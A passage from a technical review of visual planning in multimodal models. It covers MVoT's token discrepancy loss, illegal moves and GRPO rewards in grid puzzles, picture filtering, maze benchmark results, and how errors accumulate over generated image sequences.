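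Li and colleagues measured how closely the codebook and the token embeddings agree on which image codes are similar in LlamaGen, Chameleon (which MVoT builds on), and the Large Vision Model (which *Visual Planning* uses). For each code, they listed the ten most similar codes according to the codebook and the ten most similar according to the token embeddings. On average, only one code appeared on both lists. With lists of 50, the overlap was about 20%. Chance alone would produce almost no overlap, because a codebook contains thousands of codes, so the two sets of vectors are related, but only weakly.

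The mismatch can affect what a wrong prediction looks like. If the model confuses two codes that are close in the codebook, the decoder may draw ice of a slightly different shade, but if the codes are close only in the model's own embeddings, the decoder may draw something quite different.

Li and colleagues illustrated this by replacing the codes of an image with their nearest neighbours and then encoding and decoding the result ten times. When they chose the neighbours by token embedding, the colours changed and symbols such as the elf became distorted. A model in normal use does not replace every code, so the test exaggerates the effect, but it shows how different two supposedly similar codes can look.

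### The token discrepancy loss

The usual training loss does not take the appearance of a wrong code into account. For one position in the picture, let $c$ be the correct code and $P_k$ the probability that the model gives to code $k$. The cross-entropy loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_C=-\ln P_c$$

The loss depends only on the probability the model assigns to the correct code. It is the same whether the remaining probability goes to codes that look almost right or to codes that look completely wrong.

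Li and colleagues therefore added a second loss. The visual difference between the correct code and code $k$ is the mean squared error between their codebook vectors, $S_k=\mathrm{MSE}(e_c,e_k)$. If the model draws code $k$ with probability $P_k$, the average difference between the code that it draws and the correct one is

$$\mathcal{L}_D=\sum_{k=1}^{N}S_k\,P_k$$

This is the token discrepancy loss for one position. Training sums it over all image codes and minimizes $\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_C+\mathcal{L}_D$. The paper calls $S$ a similarity matrix, although a larger value means two codes are less alike.

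A codebook with three codes and two numbers per vector shows how it works. Suppose that the correct picture at one position is plain ice:

| Code | What it draws | Vector | $S_k$ | Prediction A | Prediction B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | plain ice (correct) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | slightly darker ice | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 3 | part of a hole | (0.6, 1.2) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

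For the hole, $S_3=(0.6^2+1.2^2)/2=0.9$. Both predictions give the correct code a probability of 0.6, so their cross-entropy loss is the same, $-\ln 0.6=0.51$. Their token discrepancy losses differ:

$$\mathcal{L}_D(A)=0.3\times0.1+0.1\times0.9=0.12$$

$$\mathcal{L}_D(B)=0.1\times0.1+0.3\times0.9=0.28$$

Prediction B has the higher loss because it is more likely to put part of a hole where there should be ice.

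The effect on training is visible in the gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss increases. A model computes its probabilities from raw scores $s_k$ through the softmax function, $P_k=e^{s_k}/\sum_j e^{s_j}$. Differentiating the two losses gives

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_C}{\partial s_k}=P_k-\mathbb{1}[k=c] \qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_D}{\partial s_k}=P_k\,(S_k-\mathcal{L}_D)$$

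Training lowers a score when its gradient is positive and raises it when the gradient is negative. For prediction B, cross-entropy alone gives the darker ice a gradient of 0.10 and the hole a gradient of 0.30. The additional loss changes these to 0.08 and 0.49, so training lowers the hole's score much faster and the score for the similar shade of ice slightly more slowly. The gradient for the correct code changes from −0.40 to −0.57, so training also raises its score faster.

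Li and colleagues trained MVoT with and without the additional loss:

| Measure | Maze, without | Maze, with | MiniBehavior, without | MiniBehavior, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visualization accuracy | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Pattern redundancy (lower is better) | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Correct pictures before the first error | 5.66 | 8.44 | 5.23 | 6.75 |
| Accuracy of the final answer | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.95 |

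The benefit was greater in larger mazes. As mazes grew from 3×3 to 6×6, visualization accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.56 without the loss, but only from 0.97 to 0.91 with it. In 6×6 mazes, the loss reduced pattern redundancy from 0.60 to 0.13. On FrozenLake, final-answer accuracy rose from 0.73 to 0.86.

Without the additional loss, drawing pictures brought little or no benefit. A version of the model that answered directly, with no intermediate text or pictures, scored 0.72 on Maze, 0.73 on MiniBehavior and 0.78 on FrozenLake. The version that drew pictures without the loss scored slightly higher on Maze, about the same on MiniBehavior and lower on FrozenLake.

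The comparison is good evidence that the loss improves the pictures, but weaker evidence that the mismatch between the two sets of vectors caused the errors, because a penalty that distinguishes near misses from serious errors might help even if the two sets agreed well. Measuring the overlap again after training with the loss would help separate these explanations, but the published figures are for models trained without it.

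The loss counts every position equally. On a large board, the elf occupies only a few codes and the ice occupies most of the rest, so small errors across the ice can together outweigh one serious error in the elf's cell. This may help explain why the model reproduced the background so carefully but sometimes missed the move. The visual reward in *SVoT* addresses this problem more directly by giving extra weight to foreground cells.

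### Models that use diffusion or flow matching

Many newer models do not predict image codes one after another. *UniG2U-Bench* lists 22 unified multimodal models and classifies only five as purely autoregressive, meaning that they generate an image piece by piece. Eleven use diffusion or flow matching, and three combine autoregressive generation with diffusion. The other three use discrete versions of diffusion or flow matching, which still work with codes from a fixed set.

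Flow matching, like diffusion, turns random noise into a picture. In its basic form, training mixes a noise image $x_0$ with a true image $x_1$ to obtain $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t\,x_1$, where $t$ runs from 0 to 1. The model $v_\theta$ learns the direction from noise to image by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FM}}=\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert v_\theta(x_t,t)-(x_1-x_0)\big\rVert^2$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over images, noise and values of $t$. A flow-matching model predicts continuous numbers, so it cannot confuse two codes as MVoT can. The squared error also penalizes a near miss less than a large error, which is the main property that the token discrepancy loss adds to code-based models. Most diffusion models use a similar squared error, so the mismatch that Li and colleagues measured is unlikely to be an important cause of persistence errors in flow-matching or diffusion models.

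Most large diffusion and flow models work on a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder turns back into pixels. The compressed version usually consists of continuous numbers, so there is no rounding to the nearest code, but compression can still remove fine detail such as a thin wall. The amount lost probably varies between models. Encoding and decoding a true puzzle image, as Xu and colleagues did with their tokenizer, would measure the loss for each model.

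The results from VR-Bench show that persistence errors remain in diffusion models and that compression is not the only cause. Wan and colleagues trained Wan2.2-TI2V-5B, an open-weight diffusion model, on maze videos to produce Wan-R1. They adjusted only the part that predicts the video and left the compression unchanged, so any gains must have come from better prediction. Maze Fidelity rose from 85.5% to 91.2% on regular mazes and from 83.7% to 93.3% on Trapfield. On the other three types of maze, it rose by one point or less, perhaps because it was already above 93%.

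Squared error, like the token discrepancy loss, gives no extra weight to the parts of a picture that matter most in the puzzle. A missing wall may change few pixels and so add little to the loss. *MMGR* similarly concludes from its tests that current generators are better at making each part of a picture look plausible than at preserving the state of a task. It recommends training that rewards a model for preserving that state as well as for producing a realistic picture.

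Some models also lack training in making small changes to an existing picture, which step-by-step drawing requires for every new state. Nine of the 22 models listed in *UniG2U-Bench* do not support editing an input image, in most cases because their training did not include it. The benchmark leaves out their results for tasks that require a generated image. The other 13 can edit images, but general training in editing does not necessarily teach a model to keep every wall of a maze in place.

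## Jumps, wall crossings and other illegal moves

An illegal move is a change between two images that breaks the puzzle's rules, such as the elf's diagonal jump to the gift in the 3×3 FrozenLake example. Each image can look fine on its own, so a viewer has to compare them to notice the error.

### Jumps, wall crossings and missing effects

Xu and colleagues found jumps in some of their best system's failed FrozenLake runs, and in Maze the agent sometimes passed through a wall.

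A video shows the movement, so evaluators need a rule for what counts as a wall crossing. Under the maze rubric in *VGI-Bench*, a toy car crosses a wall only if it visibly passes through and reaches the other side. Touching a wall or briefly overlapping its outline is acceptable, so slightly inaccurate drawing doesn't count as breaking a rule. The car also has to drive to the goal during the clip, so a car that jumps there fails.

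A change can also be illegal because part of a move's effect is missing, such as when the player in Sokoban pushes a box but the box doesn't move.

Lei and colleagues documented this error in Gather, a puzzle in which the player can move several cells at once and collects every coloured ball on the way. In one example, their model drew the player in its new position but left the balls on the board. Before drawing, the model had written that the balls remained unchanged, so the mistake began in the text and the picture matched it.

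Effects like these seem harder to predict than positions. When Lei and colleagues gave their best model a correct history and asked for a single step on harder 6×6 Gather boards, it wrote the player's new position correctly 89.1% of the time but the record of collected balls only 41.5%. On ordinary 4×4 boards, the figures were 93.3% and 74.9%. The new position depends only on the starting cell, the direction and the number of steps, but the record of collected balls depends on every cell along the way. The model wrote these predictions as text, but a picture based on a wrong record will probably show the wrong balls.

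### Why imitation has no separate penalty for breaking a rule

The simpler of the two systems in *Visual Planning* learned only by imitation. It received the pictures so far from a shortest route, $v_{\le i}$, and learned to predict the next one, $v_{i+1}$, by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(v_{i+1}\mid v_{\le i})\big]$$

Like the cross-entropy loss for single image codes, this loss depends only on the probability of the correct output, here the next picture.

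Suppose the elf in the 3×3 example has already moved left and now stands in row 3, column 2, directly below the gift. Two models each give the correct picture, with the elf on the gift, a probability of 0.7. Model A gives the remaining 0.3 to a legal detour into the bottom left corner, while Model B gives it to an illegal diagonal jump to row 2, column 1. Both models have the same loss, $-\ln 0.7=0.36$.

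Imitation discourages illegal moves indirectly. Every example shows a legal move, and raising the probability of the correct picture leaves less probability for the others. But no example labels a move as illegal, so when the model is unsure of the best move, the loss does not favour a legal alternative over an illegal one.

The token discrepancy loss in MVoT does not solve the problem of illegal moves, because it measures how different a wrong image code looks from the correct one. An elf in the wrong cell changes about as much of the picture whether it got there legally or not.

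### Random walks first, then rewards

Xu and colleagues trained their best system in two stages, starting with random walks. The loss was the same as in imitation, but each target picture was chosen at random from all the legal next states, so the model learned to draw legal moves without preferring any of them. For FrozenLake, this stage used 170,621 pairs of inputs and target pictures, compared with 12,806 for imitation. Afterwards the model still planned almost at random, with an exact match of 11.1% on FrozenLake, 9.6% on Maze and 0.5% on MiniBehavior.

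The random walks prepare the model for reinforcement learning, in which it tries out moves and receives rewards for them. The moves need to vary because the model learns by comparing their rewards. A model that has learned by imitation tends to draw the same move every time, so all its attempts receive the same reward.

The second stage uses a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each training example, it works as follows:

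1. The model receives correct pictures from a shortest route and generates ten candidates for the next picture.
2. The checking program compares each candidate with the last picture and works out the move.
3. A candidate that shows an illegal move, or that the program cannot interpret, earns −5.
4. For a legal move, the program looks up the remaining distance to the goal, which it has calculated in advance for every cell. The candidate earns 1 if the distance has become shorter and 0 if it has not.
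5. Training makes candidates with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

With these rewards, models A and B get very different results. Model A earns $0.7\times1+0.3\times0=0.7$ on average, and model B earns $0.7\times1+0.3\times(-5)=-0.8$.

In its standard form, GRPO turns the reward $r^{(k)}$ of candidate $k$ into an advantage by comparing it with the rest of the group:

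$$A^{(k)}=\frac{r^{(k)}-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Suppose that six of the ten candidates make progress, three are legal but useless and one is illegal. The mean reward is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 1.76. The advantage is 0.51 for each candidate that makes progress, −0.06 for each useless one and −2.90 for the illegal one. Training therefore strongly discourages the illegal move but barely discourages the useless ones. If the illegal candidate is replaced by one that makes progress, the advantage of a useless move becomes −1.53. The model therefore gets a strong signal to avoid useless moves only once its illegal moves have become rare.

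The full objective, which training maximizes, also limits how quickly the model changes:

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G}\min\!\Big(\rho^{(k)}A^{(k)},\ \mathrm{clip}\big(\rho^{(k)},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon\big)A^{(k)}\Big)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\Vert\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)\right]$$

$G$ is the number of candidates, here ten. The ratio $\rho^{(k)}$ is the probability of candidate $k$ under the updated model divided by its probability when the model generated it. Clipping removes the benefit of moving this ratio further than $\epsilon$ from 1. The last term, weighted by $\beta = 0.001$, penalizes the model for moving away from a fixed reference model.

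### How much the rewards reduced illegal moves

Multiplying the share of plans that failed by the invalid-failure ratio gives the proportion of all plans with an invalid move. For Maze, the calculation is

$$41.0\%\times73.7\%\approx30\% \qquad 25.5\%\times25.1\%\approx6\%$$

after imitation and after reinforcement learning respectively. The table gives the results for all three puzzles, in percent:

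| Puzzle and training | Exact match | Failed plans | Failures with an invalid move | All plans with an invalid move | All plans that failed without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, imitation | 75.4 | 24.6 | 60.6 | 14.9 | 9.7 |
| FrozenLake, reinforcement | 91.6 | 8.4 | 36.9 | 3.1 | 5.3 |
| Maze, imitation | 59.0 | 41.0 | 73.7 | 30.2 | 10.8 |
| Maze, reinforcement | 74.5 | 25.5 | 25.1 | 6.4 | 19.1 |
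| MiniBehavior, imitation | 33.8 | 66.2 | 78.3 | 51.8 | 14.4 |
| MiniBehavior, reinforcement | 75.8 | 24.2 | 29.6 | 7.2 | 17.0 |

Invalid moves became about one-fifth as common on FrozenLake and Maze and one-seventh as common on MiniBehavior. But on Maze and MiniBehavior, a larger share of plans failed without an invalid move. Some plans apparently became legal but not optimal, as one would expect when the reward penalizes an invalid move much more than a detour.

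The extra random-walk images do not explain the improvement. Xu and colleagues also trained a model by imitation after the random-walk stage, and it averaged 60.8% exact match on FrozenLake, below the 75.4% from imitation alone.

The figures may overstate how well the model learned the rules, because the program that gave the rewards also counted the errors.

The improvement also did not carry over well to larger boards. On 7×7 boards, one size larger than any in training, exact match was 20.4% for FrozenLake and 10.0% for Maze. On 9×9 MiniBehavior boards, it was 0.4%. Xu and colleagues do not report how many of these failures contained invalid moves, so the model may have broken rules, chosen poor routes or both.

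The same rewards did not help a model that planned in text. Qwen 2.5-VL, a language model that can read images, reached 68.6% on FrozenLake after imitation but only 54.4% after reinforcement learning with these rewards. Xu and colleagues mainly blame errors in reading the board. They also suspect that the rewards taught the model to make legal moves first and to choose among them only later.

In one failed Maze run, the agent crossed a wall and then followed an optimal route from its new position. Each later step was correct given the image before it, so someone who saw only the images after the crossing would find no error. This single example suggests that the model can find a good route from a position it could not legally have reached.

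### Sampling several pictures and filtering them

Another approach is to generate several pictures for each move and discard the bad ones. In *Planning with Unified Multimodal Models*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built Uni-Plan, which does this with a single open unified multimodal model, BAGEL. Before fine-tuning, BAGEL kept a maze largely unchanged, and its main error was putting the character in the wrong place.

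In Uni-Plan, the model proposes several actions, draws the result of each and estimates how many steps would then remain. The system continues from the most promising branches. To filter the pictures, the model infers which action would lead from the situation before to the one after. If this differs from the chosen action, the system rejects the picture. It also compares the number of objects in the two pictures to catch any that have vanished or doubled.

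Sun and colleagues tested the filter on Language Table, a simulated task in which a robot rearranges coloured blocks. The table gives the share of successful plans:

| Branches kept | Actions tried per branch | With filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.63 | 0.25 |

A wider search helped a great deal with the filter but hardly at all without it. This is probably because a search picks the outcome that looks best, and an incorrect image can show more progress than the action would really bring. Trying more actions makes the system more likely to choose such an image.

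This evidence does not extend to the grid puzzles. Uni-Plan solved 95% of FrozenLake puzzles and 83% of those in Mini-BEHAVIOR, a set of tasks related to the MiniBehavior puzzle described earlier. But it drew only one picture for each action in these puzzles, compared with four on Language Table and eight in a real-robot task. With one picture, the filter has no alternatives to choose from, so the high scores probably come mostly from fine-tuning and search.

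The filter still fails when all the sampled pictures are wrong. In one run, the model drew a block in the wrong place and then kept trying to move other blocks to the same target. In another, an object was missing from the picture, and the planner kept moving other objects to that spot. Sun and colleagues note such failures are more likely when the model has little training data.

The filter tests whether a picture shows the chosen action, not whether the rules allow that action. If the model chooses "right" when a wall is in the way, and the picture shows the agent on the far side of the wall, the inferred action is also "right". The picture could pass because the actions match and no object is missing, and the model would reject it only if it noticed the wall.

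### Writing out the rules before drawing

Lei and colleagues address this more directly in SVoT. Before each new state, the model writes down which conditions apply to the move and what effects follow. It then writes the positions of the objects, checks the conditions and effects again, and draws the picture. In Sokoban, there are three cases:

- If the next cell is empty, the player moves there and the boxes stay where they are.
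- If the next cell contains a box and the cell beyond it is empty, the player and the box both move one cell.
- If the next cell is a wall, lies outside the board or contains a box that cannot move, nothing changes.

Training begins with worked examples and continues with GRPO, using four samples at a time. The written check and the written state each earn a reward equal to the share of their parts that are correct:

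$$r(\hat y,y)=\frac{1}{|P(y)|}\sum_{p\in P(y)}\mathbb{1}\big[p(\hat y)=p(y)\big]$$

$P(y)$ is the set of parts that the program looks for in the correct text $y$, such as the player's position or the phrase "with no block above it". The model's text is $\hat y$. Half the reward comes from the check. The other half comes from the state when the model writes one, or from the similarity between the picture and the true image when it draws.

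These rewards penalize illegal moves only mildly. Suppose a written Sokoban state has three parts: the action, the player's position and the positions of the boxes. If the model moves the player into a wall and gets everything else right, it still earns two thirds of the reward for the state. The reward for the written check targets the error more directly, because the model also loses credit for failing to mention the wall.

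The following table shows how often different versions stated the correct final situation on 6×6 boards. In each cell, the first number is for ordinary tests and the second for harder ones, in percent:

| Version | Maze | FrozenLake | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SVoT | 81.7 / 36.7 | 83.3 / 55.0 | 68.3 / 48.3 |
| No reward for the written checks | 70.0 / 26.7 | 80.0 / 40.0 | 55.0 / 33.3 |
| No pictures | 70.0 / 25.0 | 63.3 / 45.0 | 45.0 / 26.7 |
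| No reinforcement learning | 38.3 / 16.7 | 51.7 / 38.3 | 26.7 / 16.7 |
| No reinforcement learning or written checks | 33.3 / 16.7 | 40.0 / 28.3 | 20.0 / 16.7 |
| MVoT | 26.7 / 3.3 | 40.0 / 20.0 | 6.7 / 6.7 |

Reinforcement learning made the largest difference, even though the version without it trained on worked examples for as many total passes through the data. The effect was especially large in Maze and Sokoban, where many moves are blocked or push a box. In this version of Maze, a move into a wall should leave the agent where it is.

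Without reinforcement learning, written checks brought little benefit. Removing them lowered accuracy by about 5 to 12 points on the ordinary tests and made no difference on the harder Maze and Sokoban tests. Rewarding the checks raised every accuracy score. Lei and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning without written checks, so the results do not show how much the checks contribute to its success.

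The pictures also improved. On the harder 5×5 mazes, every object was correct in 84.2% of the full version's pictures, compared with 66.7% of MVoT's. On the harder 6×6 Gather boards, the share rose only from 32.5% to 38.3%. Writing out the effects helps only if the model gets them right, and in Gather it often miscounted the balls.

### Broken rules and unfinished paths

A model that draws its whole route in a single image can avoid illegal moves by drawing very little. *Probing Visual Planning in Image Editing Models* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides failures into two kinds: constraint violations, where the path crosses walls or runs straight from start to finish, and incomplete solutions, where the model typically draws a valid path from the start but stops before the end.

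They gave models 2,800 mazes with square, triangular, hexagonal and circular layouts, from 3×3 to 16×16, and asked for a blue path with everything else unchanged. Coverage is the share of the correct path that the model drew. Violation is the share of the drawn path that lies elsewhere. The last column of the table appears to give the share of first attempts that matched the correct path exactly. All figures are in percent:

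| Model | Coverage | Violation | Correct on first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 59.0 | 62.9 | 5.4 |
| NanoBanana-Pro | 64.2 | 47.8 | 4.8 |
| Seedream-4.5 | 25.7 | 16.9 | 2.1 |
| Janus-Pro | 1.9 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
| BAGEL | 27.2 | 28.9 | 0.0 |
| BAGEL, fine-tuned | 51.0 | 12.2 | 11.5 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 28.5 | 19.4 | 1.4 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit, fine-tuned | 47.4 | 13.0 | 35.8 |

Janus-Pro had the lowest violation because it drew almost none of the path. Seedream-4.5 also had low violation because it left paths unfinished, while NanoBanana-Pro often drew paths all over the maze. Violation alone is therefore a poor guide to how well a model follows the rules.

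Violation is also not a count of wall crossings. A legal wrong turn into a dead end raises it, just as a path through a wall can. A shortcut through a wall between two cells of the correct path may not raise it, because both cells belong to that path. Coverage would fall, however, because the shortcut skips part of the correct path.

Fine-tuning on 3×3 mazes reduced violation and increased coverage in both BAGEL and Qwen-Image-Edit, so neither model improved simply by drawing less. When Zhou and colleagues trained BAGEL on larger mazes, it often drew correct sections near the start and end of difficult mazes but failed to connect them, which can produce a picture that contains no illegal moves but is useless as a plan.

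They also compared drawing the route in a single edit with drawing it step by step, using the same starting model and the same 3×3 hexagonal mazes for training. With five attempts each, the single edit scored 23.3% on hexagonal mazes and step-by-step drawing scored 18.7%. On square mazes, which neither had trained on, the scores were 30.0% and 5.7%. The single edit took about 7.5 seconds, while step-by-step drawing took about 29 to 41 images and between 5 and 12 minutes. The step-by-step model was trained only by imitation, so the comparison does not show how it would perform if training also penalized illegal moves.

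Fine-tuned editing models can score much higher than these figures. After training on mazes up to 6×6 from VFScale, a separate set of mazes, BAGEL solved 92.5% of 10×10 mazes with one attempt each, and 36.2% of 15×15 mazes.

### Results for newer image models

Newer general-purpose image models still have difficulty with mazes when they receive no special training. Zhao, Song and Wang (2026), in *GenPuzzle*, tested three of them in September 2026 on puzzles that require an image as the answer. Scores run from 0 to 100:

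| Task | Seedream 5.0 Pro | Nano Banana 2.0 | GPT Image 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner mazes | 33.3 | 29.7 | 29.7 |
| Intermediate mazes | 31.8 | 31.8 | 30.2 |
| Advanced mazes | 28.6 | 29.2 | 28.6 |
| Board games | 66.7 | 44.6 | 42.0 |
| 4×4 Sudoku | 96.2 | 72.2 | 60.3 |
| Matchstick equations | 10.7 | 3.0 | 0.3 |

Some of the failed mazes are polished pictures in which a clear red path crosses a wall or stops before the goal. An AI judge graded each picture from 0 to 3, so a score of 33 means an average grade of about 1, not that the model solved a third of the mazes. The scores hardly fall as the mazes become harder, perhaps because most pictures received the same low grade at every level.

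The judge is accurate enough for broad comparisons. Its average score for a model on a task differed from the human score by a mean of 5.7 points. However, Zhao and colleagues warn that it can misread thin paths in individual pictures.

*GenOlympiad* (2026) records a related test from October 2026 in which GPT-Image-2 and Seedream both failed to draw a maze with exactly three routes from start to end, each marked in a different colour. The test was a single prompt that required the models to design the maze as well as solve it.

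The other tasks in *GenPuzzle* show that difficulty depends strongly on the puzzle. Seedream 5.0 Pro filled in small Sudoku grids almost perfectly, and a program rather than the AI judge checked the digits. The board-game scores include partial credit for the layout and preserving the other pieces, so they do not measure the share of moves that were legal.

In the matchstick task, which allows no partial credit, the model has to correct an equation by moving an exact number of sticks, without adding or removing any. Many of the failed pictures showed a true equation with the wrong total number of sticks, so a viewer who checked only the arithmetic would have accepted them.

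## How errors build up over successive images

Drift is a gap between the generated states and the true ones that grows as steps accumulate. It can arise in any system that generates new images from its own earlier ones, because a mistake in one image becomes part of the input for the next. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes the same problem in world models, which predict how a situation changes after an action. Such a model can be accurate over a single step and still fail over many, because small errors feed into later predictions.

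It is less clear how much drift occurs in images generated during planning. Wrong images came in long unbroken sequences in MVoT's mazes, but imperfect images did almost no harm in the FrozenLake runs of *Visual Planning*.

### The gap between training and use

A model that draws step by step usually trains on true images of the earlier states ($v$), but in use it has only the start image and its own pictures ($\hat v$):

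$$\text{training: } \pi_\theta(v_{i+1}\mid v_0,v_1,\dots,v_i) \qquad \text{use: } \pi_\theta(v_{i+1}\mid v_0,\hat v_1,\dots,\hat v_i)$$

When the generated images contain errors, the model has to continue from inputs that were absent from its training. Reinforcement learning did not close this gap between training and use in *Visual Planning*, because the model still generated its ten candidates from a correct series of images.

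The consequences depend on the kind of error. A picture with two elves is unlike anything in the training data, so the model may respond to it unpredictably. A picture with one elf drawn cleanly in the wrong cell looks like an ordinary training picture, and the model may draw every later move correctly from the wrong starting point. That single mistake then leaves the elf one cell off until the end of the run.

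Developers can narrow the gap by training on imperfect inputs. Li and colleagues did this for MVoT by repeatedly encoding and decoding the input images. This prepares the model for blurred detail but not for a misplaced agent, because the process is not meant to move anything in the image.

Another approach is to train the model on sequences it generated itself. *Scaling Unified Multimodal Models to Long-Horizon Interleaved Generation* (2026) applies this approach to long series of text and images, such as scenes with several characters. This reduces the mismatch between training and generation, but errors still accumulate when an early image contains a serious mistake. The system also controls which earlier images it reuses, which helps but cannot correct every error already in the sequence.

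### What independent errors would look like

The simplest model of a long sequence ignores drift and assumes that each image is correct with probability $p$, regardless of the earlier images. The probability that all $n$ images are correct is then $p^n$. With $p=0.95$ and $n=10$, this is 0.60, so about four sequences in ten would contain at least one incorrect image.

The same assumption predicts how many correct images come before the first error. Image $k$ belongs to this unbroken run only if the first $k$ images are all right, which has probability $p^k$. The expected length of the run is therefore

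$$E=\sum_{k=1}^{n}p^k=\frac{p\,(1-p^n)}{1-p}$$

For $p=0.95$ and $n=10$, it is 7.6 images.

Drift breaks the assumption that errors are independent, because an image is less likely to be correct if the one before it is wrong. For a given share of correct images, more sequences are entirely correct when the errors cluster. Suppose a model generates ten sequences of ten images, and five of the 100 images are wrong. If the errors fall in five different sequences, five sequences are entirely correct, but if they all fall in one, nine are.

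### Runs of errors in MVoT's pictures

The averages that Li and colleagues published for MVoT allow a rough test of the formula above. The predictions in this table come from putting those averages into the formula and are not results from the paper. "The loss" is the token discrepancy loss.

| Pictures | Share correct | Moves per puzzle | Correct before first error, if independent | Correct before first error, reported |
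|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, with the loss | 93.4% | 9.11 | 6.55 | 8.44 |
| Maze, without the loss | 63.9% | 9.11 | 1.74 | 5.66 |
| MiniBehavior, with the loss | 96.8% | 7.83 | 6.80 | 6.75 |
| MiniBehavior, without the loss | 79.4% | 7.83 | 3.22 | 5.23 |

In Maze, the unbroken runs of correct images are much longer than they would be if errors were independent. MVoT drew an average of 9.11 images per puzzle, of which about 8.51 (93.4%) were correct, and 8.44 of those came before the first error. About 0.06 correct images per puzzle came after an error, compared with 0.60 wrong images per puzzle. The 0.06 is a small difference between two averages, so its exact value is uncertain, but few images after an error can have been correct.

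The pattern is clearer in the results without the loss, where errors were common. An average of 3.45 images per puzzle came at or after the first error, and only about 0.17 of them were correct.

The 93.4% implies a different share of entirely correct sequences depending on whether errors carry over to later images. If errors were independent, about 54% of the sequences would be entirely correct. If every image after an error were also wrong, a 1.5% chance of going wrong at each step would produce the reported run of 8.44 images, and about 87% of the sequences would be entirely correct.

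Long runs of correct images occur even when all the mazes are the same size, so a mixture of small and large mazes does not explain them. In 6×6 mazes, 90.9% of the images were correct and the sequences had about 11 images. If errors were independent, an average of about 6.5 images would be correct before the first error, but the reported average is 10.03.

The runs do not prove that one wrong picture caused the next, because some mazes may be hard to draw from beginning to end. If 6.6% of the mazes had only wrong pictures and the rest had none, the average number of correct pictures before the first error would be 8.51, close to the reported value, even if no error caused another.

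The trail of arrows in the Maze pictures also makes runs of wrong pictures more likely, because a misplaced arrow should remain in later pictures. The agent's position carries over too. One misplaced move can therefore make several pictures count as wrong, even if the model draws every later move correctly from where the agent stands. Scoring each picture twice, once against the true state and once against the model's own previous picture, would show which later errors are new.

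In MiniBehavior, where pictures show only the agent's current position, errors could be independent or come in runs. With the loss, the prediction of 6.80 almost equals the reported 6.75, which suggests independent errors. But the prediction assumes one picture for each listed move, and there may have been fewer. Dividing the 6.75 correct steps by the correct ratio of 0.962 gives about 7.0 pictures per puzzle, perhaps because some sequences stop when an action fails. The prediction would then be 6.2, and the reported figure would again suggest that errors come in runs.

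The published MiniBehavior figures are also slightly inconsistent. The four board sizes have equal numbers of test puzzles, so their results should average to the published overall figure of 6.75 correct steps, but they average 7.02. Without the loss, errors cluster in consecutive pictures under either assumption about the number of pictures.

### Errors that persist and errors that a model corrects

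A mistake in one image can carry over to later ones. *UniCanvas* draws its text as part of the image and continues from the latest image alone. In one failed run, a wrong agent state appeared in the same place until the end. In the worst cases, the layout or the text became nonsensical and the sequence lost coherence.

In another run, the model drew a wrong action and the next state was also incorrect, but the later images returned to a valid course and the agent reached the goal. An error in one image therefore does not always persist through the rest of the sequence, even in a system that cannot refer back to the start image.

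*Reciprocal World Models* (2026) compares several systems on Maze, FrozenLake and MiniBehavior. In one FrozenLake run, the system NWM drew the elf twice at step 2 and later distorted the whole scene. This order is consistent with an unfamiliar image leading to further errors, but one run is not enough to establish that the second elf caused the distortion. Two other systems left the elf out of later images.

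The paper's own system, RecWM, checks whether the chosen actions and the generated images agree. In one example, these checks changed an early action and the agent reached the correct destination, whereas without them it ended up at the wrong one. Such checks are most useful early in a run, before later steps depend on a mistake.

### Replacing the model's pictures with true images

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* lists methods that periodically check long predictions against real observations. The FrozenLake test in which Xu and colleagues gave the model a true image after every step took this idea to its limit. Exact match, in percent, changed little on any size of board:

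| Board | Own pictures | True images |
|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 97.6 | 98.4 |
| 4×4 | 95.6 | 95.2 |
| 5×5 | 90.8 | 93.2 |
| 6×6 | 82.4 | 81.6 |
| Average | 91.6 | 92.1 |

The overall gain is about 5 puzzles in 1,000. On the largest boards, where drift should do the most harm, the model solved two fewer puzzles with true images than with the ones it generated.

This is good evidence that surface noise, meaning blurred artwork and similar flaws that leave every object in its cell, did not build up into planning errors.

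The test reveals little about the effects of errors that change the state. The first invalid or wasteful step determines both exact match and progress rate, so supplying a correct image afterwards cannot change either score. Neither measure can therefore show whether a vanished elf or an illegal jump leads to further errors.

The replacement could still have helped when the elf moved correctly but a hole disappeared, because the checking program might accept that step and the next true image would restore the hole. If such hidden changes had often caused errors, exact match would have risen noticeably. They were probably rare on these boards, or the model could correct for them using the start image, which remained in its input.

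The plans were also short, averaging about 3.2 pictures per FrozenLake puzzle (819.2 image codes, at 256 codes per picture). MVoT's maze sequences were almost three times as long. Xu and colleagues ran the replacement test only on FrozenLake and only with the version trained by reinforcement learning. The version trained by imitation, which made far more invalid moves, might have gained more from true images.

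### Larger boards and longer plans

The table sets the same model's low scores on boards one size larger than any in its training beside its scores on familiar sizes. All figures are in percent, with 250 puzzles for each larger board:

| Puzzle | Exact match, familiar sizes | Exact match, larger board | Progress rate, familiar sizes | Progress rate, larger board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake (7×7) | 91.6 | 20.4 | 93.2 | 31.2 |
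| Maze (7×7) | 74.5 | 10.0 | 77.6 | 21.6 |
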